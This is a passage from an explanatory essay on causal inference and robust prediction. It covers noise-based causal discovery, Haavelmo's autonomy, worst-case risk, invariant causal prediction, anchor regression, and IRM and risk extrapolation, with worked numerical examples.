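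Randomised experiments sometimes contradict careful regressions. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* cites a 1987 study by Fraker and Maynard that compared regression estimates for government jobs programmes with results from randomised experiments. None of the 12 estimates for one programme came reasonably close to the experimental result, and four of 12 did for another. The essay suggests that shared causes are the usual source of correlations, because indirect connections in a large causal network vastly outnumber direct ones. It acknowledges that this is unproven, and two programmes are too few to show how often regressions fail elsewhere.

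Time order is an easier remedy. If a town always spends its advertising budget before it makes the corresponding sales, those sales cannot have caused the spending, which rules out the reversed model. This assumes that the recorded dates are right and that the budget did not respond to a forecast of sales. Time order cannot rule out model B, because prosperity could raise advertising first and sales later. Verma and Pearl suspect a hidden common cause of two events when every graph over the recorded variables that fits the data has an arrow from the later event to the earlier one.

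The shape of the noise can also reveal the causal direction. Suppose model A holds, but X and the noise are each spread evenly over an interval instead of following a bell curve, with the same variances as before. X then lies between −1.73 and 1.73, and the noise between −0.75 and 0.75. In a regression of Y on X, the residual (the part of Y that the line misses) has the same spread at every value of X.

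A regression of X on Y also has a slope of 0.9, but its residual depends on Y. When Y = 0, the residual can be anything between −0.84 and 0.84. When Y has its largest possible value, 2.31, X and the noise must both be at their maximum, so the residual has only one possible value. The residual is independent of the input only in the true direction. With normal variables, it is independent in both directions and can't be used to tell them apart, because a regression residual is always uncorrelated with the input, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent.

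*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) extends this idea to many variables. Given enough data, its method recovers every arrow and its strength without experiments or information about time order. The method assumes that all effects are linear, no variable causes itself through a loop, the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and there are no hidden common causes.

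The last assumption rules out model B from the start. If model B were true and its variables were not normal, neither direction would leave an independent residual, so a large enough sample could at least show that both direct explanations are wrong. But Shimizu and colleagues warn that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions, and that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model.

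Curvature can also reveal the causal direction, even when the noise is normal. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, use the example y = x + x³ + noise. The values of y have the same spread around the curve at every x, but the distribution of x changes shape with y, so no curve plus independent noise can describe the reverse direction. They prove that if the cause and the noise are both normal, a reverse model of this kind exists only when the relation is a straight line. The advertising example is therefore an exceptional case, though the direction would also be hard to determine from a small sample if the relation were nearly straight and the noise nearly normal.

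Their method fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the residuals are independent of the input. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much dependence if there were really none, so a tiny p-value counts against that direction. They report three real datasets where the answer is known:

| Data | p-value, true direction | p-value, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
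| Old Faithful geyser: length of an eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone (a shellfish): age → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations: altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The true direction fits far better each time, but three datasets are a small test. Hoyer and colleagues use a 2% threshold in their simulations, and at that threshold they would reject both directions for the weather data. They also paired each wait between eruptions with the length of the eruption that followed, and both directions clearly failed.

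The method assumes that the noise is added to the curve and has the same distribution everywhere, and that no hidden variable affects both observed variables. The abalone data violate the assumption about noise, since shell length varies more at some ages than at others, but the method still favours the right direction. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2014) shows that under mild conditions, additive noise makes it possible to identify the whole graph over many variables, not just its Markov equivalence class.

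Assumptions about the size of the noise can also help. If X causes Y and both have noise of the same variance, Y varies more than X because it has its own noise plus the variation caused by X, so the more variable quantity is the effect. But this comparison depends on the units, and rescaling both variables to variance 1, as in the shop data, removes the difference. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) lists noise variances among the possible remedies, along with data from many environments. Christiansen adds instrumental variables, which influence X but affect Y only through X.

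## Why would a predictor built on causes hold up when others break?

Suppose we know which variables cause Y, either from an experiment or from understanding how the system works. A predictor that uses only those causes loses whatever the other features could add, but it may keep working when the system changes, because many changes elsewhere in the system don't alter the relation between Y and its causes. Economists developed this idea in the 1940s, and machine learning researchers took it up much later.

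### Autonomy

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea with a car in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944). Speed tests on a flat, dry road could show how the position of the gas pedal determines the car's top speed. A driver could use this relation to hold a chosen speed, but it has little autonomy because it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy because each describes how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens in the others.

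Haavelmo calls a relation confluent if it results from combining several more basic ones. In his simplified model of an economy, prices rise when banks lend more than they take in as savings, which happens when the interest rate is below a "normal" rate. Suppose that for some years the banks also follow a rule of raising the interest rate whenever they lend more than they take in. Interest rates and prices then rise together, so a forecaster could predict one from the other. But if the banks dropped the rule and held the interest rate above the normal rate, prices would fall. The correlation would break because it depended on the rule, but the equations for saving, borrowing and prices would still hold.

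A relation is more autonomous if it would still hold under more of the changes that could happen. Nobody can tell how autonomous a relation is from its equation alone, since two models can contain equations of the same form, one autonomous and the other not. Finding autonomous relations takes intuition and factual knowledge, and Haavelmo calls it "an art".

A year earlier, Haavelmo had used equations of this kind to predict the effects of a policy, as Pearl (2014) recounts in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*. To work out consumption if the government fixed national income, Haavelmo changed the equation for income and kept those for consumption and investment. Pearl traces the modern do-notation to this step. Closing the mine in the mining town was the same kind of operation. The assumption that one equation can change while the others stay the same is now called modularity.

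*On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, a 2012 paper that brought these ideas into machine learning, adds the related assumption that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect, and that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The paper's example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. The basic machinery is plausibly much the same across species whose genomes differ, so a causal model of splicing fitted to one species might work for another.

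### Why the relation to the direct causes stays the same

Let Y := f(C, N), where C stands for all the direct causes of Y and N is noise that is independent of them. Consider any intervention that leaves this equation and the distribution of N unchanged and keeps N independent of C. Then for any value c that the causes can take,

P(Y ≤ y | C = c) = P(f(c, N) ≤ y | C = c) = P(f(c, N) ≤ y).

The first step replaces Y with its equation, and the second uses the independence of N and C. The last expression contains only f and the distribution of N. The intervention changed neither, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same before and after. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and credits the result to Haavelmo. The result explains why 80% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people in the mining town are ill in normal times, after the powder and in the influenza winter.

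The proof does not work for a symptom. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease given a cough depends on the equation for coughing and on the overall disease rate, so a change in either can alter it. Even for the causes, the proof only shows that the relation stays the same. A predictor still has to learn that relation, and it may learn the wrong value for C = c if the training data contain no examples with C = c.

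### The worst case

A forecaster who does not know which change is coming might compare predictors by their worst-case risk, the largest expected error over a stated set of possible distributions. Suppose that Y := bX + N, where N has mean 0 and variance σ², and that the predictor is mX. If someone sets X without regard to N, the prediction misses by (b − m)X + N, so the mean squared error is

E[(Y − mX)²] = (b − m)² · E[X²] + σ².

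The cross term, 2(b − m) · E[XN], is zero because X and N are independent and N averages 0. If the fitted slope m equals the true slope b, the error stays at σ² however large X becomes; otherwise it grows without limit as X grows. If b = 1, m = 0.9 and σ² = 1, the error is 2 when X = 10, 101 when X = 100, and 10,001 when X = 1,000. The causal slope is therefore the only one with a finite worst-case risk over all possible settings of X, and that risk is σ².

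Durand (2023), summarizing work by Meinshausen in *From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation*, gives the same argument for many features. The argument requires that interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction, as Christiansen and colleagues state. If only one feature can vary that much and the others do not respond to it, only that feature's slope has to be right.

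The infinite risk comes from allowing infinitely large changes. In model B of the shops, where prosperity drives both advertising and sales, the true slope is 0, so the causal predictor always predicts average sales. Its error is 1, against 0.19 for the regression. If head office adds an amount δ to every town's advertising, the regression's error becomes 0.19 + 0.81δ². The regression predicts better until δ reaches 1, which is one standard deviation of advertising. At δ = 10, its error is 81.19.

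The result also holds for curves and hidden causes. Let Y := f(X) + N, where N now includes the effects of hidden causes and may be correlated with X in the training data. Christiansen and colleagues prove that f minimises the worst-case risk if at least one of the possible interventions makes X independent of the hidden causes. Under every intervention on X, the risk of f is the variance of N. Under the intervention that makes X independent of the hidden causes, any other function has that same risk plus its average squared distance from f, so its worst-case risk cannot be lower than that of f.

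If no possible intervention removes the link, some other function may have a lower worst-case risk than f. The two functions cannot be very different, because the average squared distance between them is at most four times the variance of N. Finding the other function requires knowing which interventions could happen. It does at least as well as f in the worst case if the forecaster planned for every intervention that occurs, but it can do worse otherwise.

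Sometimes only the true slope keeps the error bounded. An example is Christiansen and colleagues' policy that sets X to a fixed multiple of a hidden cause. For any other slope and any chosen amount, there is a model that fits the data perfectly but makes that slope's error exceed the best achievable error by that amount. The true slope avoids this, though it may not be the best slope for that policy.

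### A cause and a symptom

Let X1 be a cause of Y and X2 a symptom:

Y := X1 + N, where N has variance 1
X2 := Y + M, where M has variance v

N and M are independent of each other and of X1. In the training data, v = 1. The best predictor from the cause alone is X1, which misses by N, so its error is 1. With both features, the best predictor is the average (X1 + X2)/2, because X1 and X2 are equally accurate guesses of Y and their errors are independent. It misses by (N − M)/2, so its error is (1 + v)/4.

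The noise in the symptom may change after training, for instance if a clinic buys a cheaper thermometer. The last column shows the error, v/(1 + v), of a predictor refitted to each new value of v.

| Noise variance v | Cause alone | Average of both, as trained | Both, refitted to the new v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.91 |
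| 100 | 1 | 25.25 | 0.99 |

The causal predictor's error is 0.5 higher at v = 1 but 24.25 lower at v = 100. If v is always either 1 or 100, the causal predictor has the lower average error once v = 100 occurs more than about 2% of the time. Refitting with both features gives a lower error at every v in the table, but it requires new data, while the causal predictor's error stays the same without any.

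A predictor can also give the symptom less weight without ignoring it. The predictor X1 + w(X2 − X1) gives the symptom a weight w and has an error of (1 − w)² + w²v. The trained average has w = 0.5, and the causal predictor has w = 0 and an error of 1. If we know that v will never exceed 4, the weight with the lowest worst-case error is 0.2. Its error is 0.68 at v = 1 and 0.8 at v = 4, so it beats the causal predictor throughout that range. At v = 100, its error would be 4.64. As the limit on v rises, the best weight shrinks towards zero, and with no limit the causal predictor is best.

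Several methods look for such compromises in data. According to *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025), the guarantees that causal methods had for changes of limited strength covered only linear models until the paper extended them to nonlinear ones.

Only some changes make the trained average less accurate. Its error of (1 + v)/4 doesn't depend on X1, so it stays at 0.5 even if X1 becomes a thousand times larger, as long as both equations hold.

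### When the target's own mechanism changes

All these results depend on the equation for Y staying the same. If it changes, the causal predictor can be the worst of the three. For example, if a new strain of a disease made everyone sicker at any given level of exposure, Y might become X1 + 3 + N. Predicting from the cause alone would then give an error of 10. Averaging both features would give an error of 2.75, because the average includes the symptom, which reflects the change. Using X2 alone would give an error of 1, since X2 still differs from Y only by M.

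The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks that causal relations often hold only locally. In *Predicting 'it will work for us'*, Cartwright (2011) argues that statistical studies, including randomised trials, support claims that a treatment works somewhere, but policymakers need to know that it will work in their own setting. For example, a trial might correctly show that fertiliser raises yields on irrigated farms, but the same fertiliser might do nothing on dry land.

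One reply is that water is another cause of the yield, so the full equation, with both fertiliser and water in it, holds on every farm. The theorem then still applies, but the forecaster has to know about water and have data on how it interacts with fertiliser. If every farm in the trial had irrigation, the forecaster couldn't learn from the data that water mattered.

Cartwright, in *Modularity*, makes the stronger claim that there can be causation without modularity. Cartwright's named opponents include Pearl, the economists Cooley and LeRoy, and the philosophers Hausman and Woodward. Modularity might fail in a car, for example, where replacing the engine changes both how the pedal affects speed and how speed affects fuel consumption, so a mechanic cannot change the first relation without changing the second. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, concede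 that Cartwright exposed gaps in their earlier argument, but they reconstruct its core and reject some of the criticisms.

Robert Lucas raised a similar objection in economics in 1976, when he blamed the failed forecasts of large economic models on equations that changed when policy changed. Pearl replies to both Lucas and Cartwright that if a policy meant to raise X also alters other equations, the forecaster should ask about the whole policy with its side effects, not about do(X = x). Pearl adds that the person asking has to specify those side effects.

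This defends the mathematics well, since a causal model can represent a policy that changes several equations. The practical objection remains, because the model cannot reveal side effects that nobody put into it. The theorem about direct causes assumes that the equation for Y stays the same, and whether it does is a factual question about each new setting.

### Causes that nobody recorded

A hidden cause of Y does little harm if it is independent of the recorded causes and its distribution stays the same, because it then behaves like noise. But if the hidden cause also influences a recorded cause, the regression on that recorded cause has the wrong slope, even though it uses only a direct cause.

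In one of the mixed models for the shops, advertising raises sales with a true slope of 0.5, and prosperity raises both. The regression of sales on advertising still has a slope of 0.9. In normal times its error is 0.19, while a predictor with the true slope has an error of 0.35. If head office sets advertising to 10 everywhere, the regression's error rises to 16.35, while the other predictor's stays at 0.35. Choosing causal features is therefore not enough, because the worst-case guarantee applies to the causal function, and ordinary regression finds that function only if no hidden cause links the features to the target.

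As with the other mixed models, the records alone are not enough to determine the true slope. Christiansen and colleagues note that in such cases no method can generally guarantee good predictions under interventions.

### Features that are stable but not causal

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* presents a necessity theorem that classifies every feature as either causal or spurious. The proof assumes that a feature is causal if its relation to Y is the same in every environment. According to the theorem, any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a higher worst-case risk than the causal predictor.

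The cause-and-symptom example contradicts this. Suppose environments differ only in the distribution of X1, so v is always 1. The relation between Y and X2 then varies when X1 is ignored, which makes X2 spurious by the theorem's definition. Yet the average of X1 and X2 has an error of 0.5 in every environment, half that of the causal predictor. This works because P(Y | X1, X2) is proportional to P(Y | X1) · P(X2 | Y), and neither factor changes.

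*Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) uses the same condition for predicting from both causes and effects. The effects remain usable in a new domain if the move to that domain does not directly change how the target produces them. Knowing whether this condition holds still requires causal knowledge, but about the mechanism that produces the effects. This supports the weaker reading of the thesis, which does not restrict a predictor to direct causes.

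In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) divide features into those whose mechanisms stay the same and those whose mechanisms vary. They prove that a predictor using all the stable information can have a higher worst-case risk than one that ignores some of it.

Suppose, for example, that a clinic has two scanners and 10% of its patients are ill. Scanner A gives a positive result for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Scanner B is broken and gives a positive result for half of all patients, ill or not. These rates never change, but the rule for assigning patients to scanners does. If the assignment is random, the chance of illness is 50% after a positive result from A, 1.2% after a negative result from A, and 10% after any result from B.

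Suppose a new rule sends every healthy patient to A and every ill patient to B. A predictor that still uses the three probabilities above has a mean squared error of 0.104. Predicting 10% for everybody does better, with an error of 0.090 under this or any other rule. The scanners work as before, but the predictor relied on the assignment being unrelated to illness. Liu and colleagues show that this problem cannot arise if the target has no direct effect on anything downstream of its changeable effects. This example doesn't meet that condition, because illness directly affects the scan result and can also affect the choice of scanner, which affects the result.

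### When the input is an effect of the target

In many machine learning tasks, called anti-causal, the inputs are effects of the target. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* gives the example of recognising handwritten digits. A writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. A predictor restricted to direct causes of the label could not use the pixels. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) says that classifiers seem to solve anti-causal problems more often than causal ones.

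In an anti-causal task, the target produces the inputs, and this mechanism, P(X | Y), may stay fixed. If only the share of each label changes, Bayes' rule gives the new predictor, with P(Y | X) proportional to P(X | Y) times the new P(Y). In the mining town, where 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough, this gives the 69% chance that a coughing person is ill after the mine closes.

The town can make this correction without new diagnoses. If q is the new share of ill people, the share of all people who cough is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). The town counts the people who cough and gets 26%, so q is 20%. This works because ill and healthy people cough at different rates, and it assumes that those rates have not changed. In the influenza winter, half of the healthy people cough, so 70% of the town does. The same calculation would put the share of ill people at 75%, when it is 50%.

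The direction of causation may also affect whether unlabelled data help in semi-supervised learning, which adds inputs without labels to a set of labelled examples. If X causes Y and the mechanism is independent of its input, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the extra inputs should be useless. If Y causes X, they may help. Images of 7s, for instance, may form a cluster that a program can find without labels.

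*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* tests this prediction on results from three earlier studies. In the study of regression tasks, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets classed as anti-causal or confounded (p = 0.016, the smallest value this test can give with seven datasets). It usually brought little improvement on nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). The two studies of classification tasks show a similar pattern, but they include only four causal datasets between them. The paper describes its categorisation of those datasets as subjective and its analysis as preliminary.

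Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the direction also determines what a stable predictor should look like. They compare two tasks that both start from the text of a review:

- Predicting how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. The text influences the votes, and the analyst does not want the prediction to change when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".
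- Predicting a reviewer's star rating of a film. The rating influences the text, and the analyst does not want the prediction to depend on the film's genre.

In the first task, suppose that book buyers write more positive reviews and are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful. A predictor that ignores sentiment should give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. In the second task, predictions should have the same distribution across genres only among films with the same true rating. If romantic comedies get higher ratings in the data, requiring the same distribution across all films would discard correct information.

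Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the predictor that does best in training among those that ignore an unwanted variable also does best among them in a new domain with the same causal relations. But it does not generally have the lowest worst-case risk among all predictors. Suppose a model predicts how helpful customers will find a review, and the unwanted variable is the review's sentiment. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful. Because sentiment affects length, a predictor that ignores even the indirect effects of sentiment has to ignore length too, even if longer reviews get more helpfulness votes in every domain.

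## How can stable relationships be found in data?

A causal predictor is useful only to someone who knows the causes, and records from a single population often fit several causal models equally well. Records from more than one population can narrow the choice. Suppose the chain of shops has a second region, where careless budgeting adds random variation to each town's advertising and raises its variance from 1 to 4. If advertising causes sales (model A), a regression of sales on advertising has a slope of 0.9 in both regions. If prosperity drives both, or sales drive advertising, the slope drops to 0.225 in the second region, because most of the variation in advertising there is unrelated to sales. Comparing the two slopes therefore distinguishes model A from the other two models, even though no one planned an experiment.

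Differences between environments, such as these two regions, are therefore evidence about causes. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that machine learning usually discards this evidence. For example, different people wrote the digits in MNIST, a popular dataset of handwritten numerals, under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, but this destroyed the information about which patterns are stable from one writer to the next.

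### Invariant causal prediction

The distribution of a target given its direct causes stays the same in every environment, provided that nothing changes how the target itself arises. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this fact in reverse: if the relation between a set of features and the target differs between environments, that set cannot be the full set of direct causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

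1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test whether its relation to the target is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining subset.

The faster of two tests for linear models fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

The cause-and-symptom equations, Y := X1 + N and X2 := Y + M, show how this works. N still has variance 1. In the first environment, the variance of X1 and the variance v of the symptom's noise are both 1. In the second, both are 4. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions look like this:

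| Features used | Best weights, first environment | Best weights, second environment | Residual variance in each | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | no |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | yes |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 and 2.22 | no |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 | no |

Only {X1} passes, so the method returns X1. The analyst does not need to know the causal graph or what changed between the environments.

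If only v changes, Y has a variance of 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes along with {X1}. The two sets have no feature in common, so the method returns nothing. A change in a symptom can show that the symptom is not a cause, but it gives no evidence that anything else is.

If only the variance of X1 changes, {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass, and ICP returns their common member, X1. ICP leaves out the symptom, X2, even though including it would make the predictions more accurate, because the method is designed to find causes.

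If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every feature that the method returns is a direct cause. The true set of causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it contains every returned feature, because the method returns only features that belong to every accepted set.

Only the test of the true set of causes has to come out right, so no correction is needed for the number of tests, even though 20 features have about a million subsets. Small samples are also safe, because they let more wrong sets pass, and this can only shrink the list of features that all the accepted sets share. However, that list may be empty. With data from a single environment, the empty set is always invariant, so the method makes no causal claims.

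How much the method can find depends on how the environments differ. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal noise, it recovers every direct cause of the target if each feature has an environment in which only that feature was set to an unusual value. One extra environment is enough if the noise in all the features changed there at once. An intervention on an effect of the target only rules out that effect as a direct cause.

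Their gene-knockout data give a typical partial result. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varies clearly more in the experiments with knockouts than in those without, so the empty set of predictors fails. For a given activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes. The method therefore returns YPL273W unless some other set that omits it also passes, in which case it returns nothing.

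The analyst must not define environments by an effect of the target. Suppose someone divides the mining town into people who cough and people who don't. Among people exposed to dust, 97% of those who cough have the disease, compared with 31% of those who don't. Exposure therefore fails the test, although it is the only direct cause. Dividing people by something that came before the disease, such as their year of birth, would be safe.

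Searching all subsets also quickly becomes impossible, since a hundred features have about 10³⁰ subsets. The search can stop as soon as the empty set passes, but a search that finds causes has to go through every subset. Peters and colleagues suggest assuming that there are only a few causes, or first using an ordinary regression method to shortlist promising features. The second option weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, and even this weaker guarantee holds only if the shortlist contains all the causes with probability at least 1 − α.

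### Hidden causes and instruments

The basic version of ICP assumes that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. In the mixed model for the shops, advertising has a true effect of 0.5, but unrecorded prosperity raises the regression slope to 0.9. In the region with careless budgeting, the slope is 0.6. Advertising therefore fails the test. The empty set also fails, because the variance of sales rises from 1 to 1.75. When every set fails, the analyst at least learns that an assumption is wrong.

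Peters and colleagues describe a variant for this situation that looks for a number g such that Y − gX has the same distribution in every environment. The true effect of advertising meets this condition because subtracting it leaves only prosperity and noise, which don't differ between the regions. The variance of Y − gX is 1 − 1.8g + g² in the first region and 1.75 − 4.8g + 4g² in the second. These are equal only when g = 0.5, the true effect, which could not have been found from one region alone. Regression can't find g, so with many features the search is much harder than in the basic version.

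Instrumental variables are an older remedy. Suppose head office flips a coin for each town to decide whether it gets a discount on advertising space (A = 1) or pays a surcharge (A = −1). Prosperity H and both noise terms have variance 1, and

X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

The true effect of advertising is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67. Using the coin as an instrument recovers the true effect. Towns with the discount advertise 2 units more on average than towns with the surcharge and sell 2 units more, so each unit of advertising adds one unit of sales. The general procedure, two-stage least squares, first predicts X from the instrument and then regresses Y on those predictions. It assumes that the instrument changes X, has no connection with the hidden cause, and affects Y only through X.

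### Anchor regression

These equations come from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, who use them to show that the true effect is often not the best slope for prediction. They call A an anchor, by which they mean any recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as a location, a period or an experimental batch. The analyst needs it only for the training data. Anchor regression splits the error Y − bX into the part that a linear regression on A can predict and the rest, and chooses the slope b that minimises

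average of (the rest)² + γ × average of (the part predictable from A)².

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. With γ = 0, the method ignores all variation due to the anchor. As γ grows, the method puts more weight on errors that differ between the groups, and the slope approaches that of two-stage least squares. In the example, the slope is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

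Now suppose that every town's advertising shifts by an amount t, so X := t + H + noise. The mean squared errors are:

| Shift t | γ = 0, slope 2 | γ = 1 (ordinary), slope 1.67 | γ = 5, slope 1.29 | γ → ∞ (causal), slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2.24 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 103.0 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

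Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error over all shifts up to a certain size, which in this example is √γ. With γ = 5 the limit is 2.24, and the causal slope predicts better than anchor regression only for shifts larger than about 3.5. More generally, the guarantee covers shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times as strong as the training shifts. Choosing γ therefore means judging how large future shifts will be.

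Unlike an instrument, an anchor may affect the target directly. Suppose the discount also brings in customers because the shops advertise it, so that Y := X + 2H + A + noise. Discount towns now sell 4 units more than surcharge towns, and two-stage least squares gives a slope of 2, which overstates advertising's true effect of 1. But if head office later offers everyone a discount t times as large, the predictor with slope 2 has an error of 3 whatever t is, while the error of the causal slope is 5 + t². The error of the non-causal slope stays constant because the larger discount affects sales in the same two ways as in training, directly and through X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar result for shifts in a hidden cause. At every size of shift, the causal slope did worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression with γ = 5.

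### Invariant risk minimisation

All these methods need features that could plausibly be causes, but no single pixel in a photograph causes anyone to call it a picture of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the features and the stable relation together. In their example, most training pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so an ordinary network can do well by using the background. But the share of cows on grass may be 80% in one country and 90% in another, which is evidence that the background is unreliable.

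Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is

minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier w′ has a lower R_e(w′∘Φ).

If Φ keeps the background, the best classifier relies on it more in the second country than in the first, so no single w is best in both. If Φ keeps only the shape of the animal, one classifier can be best everywhere.

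With squared error, invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only that the average of Y for given features be the same in all environments. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) also requires the noise to have the same distribution. If the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, ICP rejects the true causes because the residuals differ, whereas IRM can accept them.

This optimisation problem is hard to solve because it contains another one for each environment. The practical version, called IRMv1, treats Φ itself as the whole predictor and minimises

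the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)².

Here w is a number that multiplies every prediction. If multiplying by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the error in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero and the predictor is penalized. In the cause-and-symptom example, the average (X1 + X2)/2 has no penalty in the first environment, where it is the best predictor. It has a penalty in the second environment, where v and the variance of X1 are 4, because multiplying it by 0.86 would reduce the error. Using X1 alone gives no penalty in either environment.

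Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, a task they built from MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and 5 to 9 as class 1, then reversed a random 25% of the labels, so that predicting perfectly from the digit would be right 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, with exceptions in 20% of cases in the first training environment and 10% in the second. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but the exceptions rise to 90% in the test environment, where a model that relies on colour is usually wrong.

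| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network that was not given the colours. This is good evidence that the penalty can remove a misleading feature, but the comparison favoured IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that its settings came from a random search that picked the network with the best accuracy in its worst environment. The search included the test environment, which a real user could not access. When they tried many random settings instead, IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training on test error. But the network that best met IRMv1's objective in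 training did worse in the test environment than always predicting 0, which is halfway between the two classes.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler signal. A predictor that relies on colour makes more mistakes in one training environment than in the other, so a difference in risk can itself be a warning. Their main method, V-REx, minimises

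the sum of the risks + β · (variance of the risks across environments).

On Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is wrong 20% of the time in the first training environment and 10% in the second. A classifier that uses only the digit is wrong 25% of the time in both. Ordinary training favours the colour classifier, and so does minimising the larger of the two error rates, because 20% is below 25%. V-REx minimises the sum of the risks plus β times their variance. If we treat the error rate as the risk, the colour classifier's variance is only 0.0025, so V-REx favours the digit classifier only when β exceeds 80.

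A second version, MM-REx, extrapolates the trend between the two environments by giving the worse one a weight above 1 and the better one a negative weight. With weights of 8 and −7, the colour classifier's weighted error is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the same as its error in the test environment, while the digit classifier's stays at 25%. Any weight above 1.5 on the worse environment gives the digit classifier the lower weighted error.

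With the settings from the IRM experiments, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7% and MM-REx 66.1%, about the same as IRMv1. Minimising the error in the worse training environment gave only 22.3%. When the environments also differed in the mix of digits or shades of colour, V-REx did better than IRMv1.

Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks can identify the causal predictor in a linear model if every feature is fixed at three different values, each in a different environment. Two values are not always enough, because the error of a wrong slope, given earlier as (b − m)²x² + σ², is the same at x = 5 and x = −5. Any third value of x gives a different error. The proof also assumes that all the causes are among the features and that the target is equally noisy in every environment.

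The last assumption matters greatly. The table below compares three methods on the cause-and-symptom equations when the stated variances rise from 1 to 4 between two environments and the others stay at 1. The results for IRMv1 and V-REx are for unlimited data, linear predictors and an extremely large penalty.

| What changes | ICP returns | IRMv1 chooses | V-REx chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1, and noise in the symptom | X1 | X1 | X1 |
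| Noise in the symptom only | nothing | X1 | X1 |
| Variance of X1 only | X1 | (X1 + X2)/2 | (X1 + X2)/2 |
| Noise in the target only | nothing (every set fails) | X1 | X2 |

In the second row, IRMv1 and V-REx find the cause where ICP returns no variables, because they choose the most accurate stable predictor, while ICP keeps only the variables shared by all the stable sets. For the same reason, IRMv1 and V-REx use the symptom in the third row. That choice is right if the symptom stays as reliable as it was in training, and the training data contained no evidence that it might not.

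In the last row, the causal predictor has an error of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. V-REx penalizes this difference, so it selects the symptom, whose error is 1 in both. Krueger and colleagues found that their method did poorly in simulations where the noise in the target varied between environments, while IRM succeeded. But if the target's noise kept rising and the symptom, X2, stayed reliable, X2 would be the better predictor.

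### How many environments are enough?

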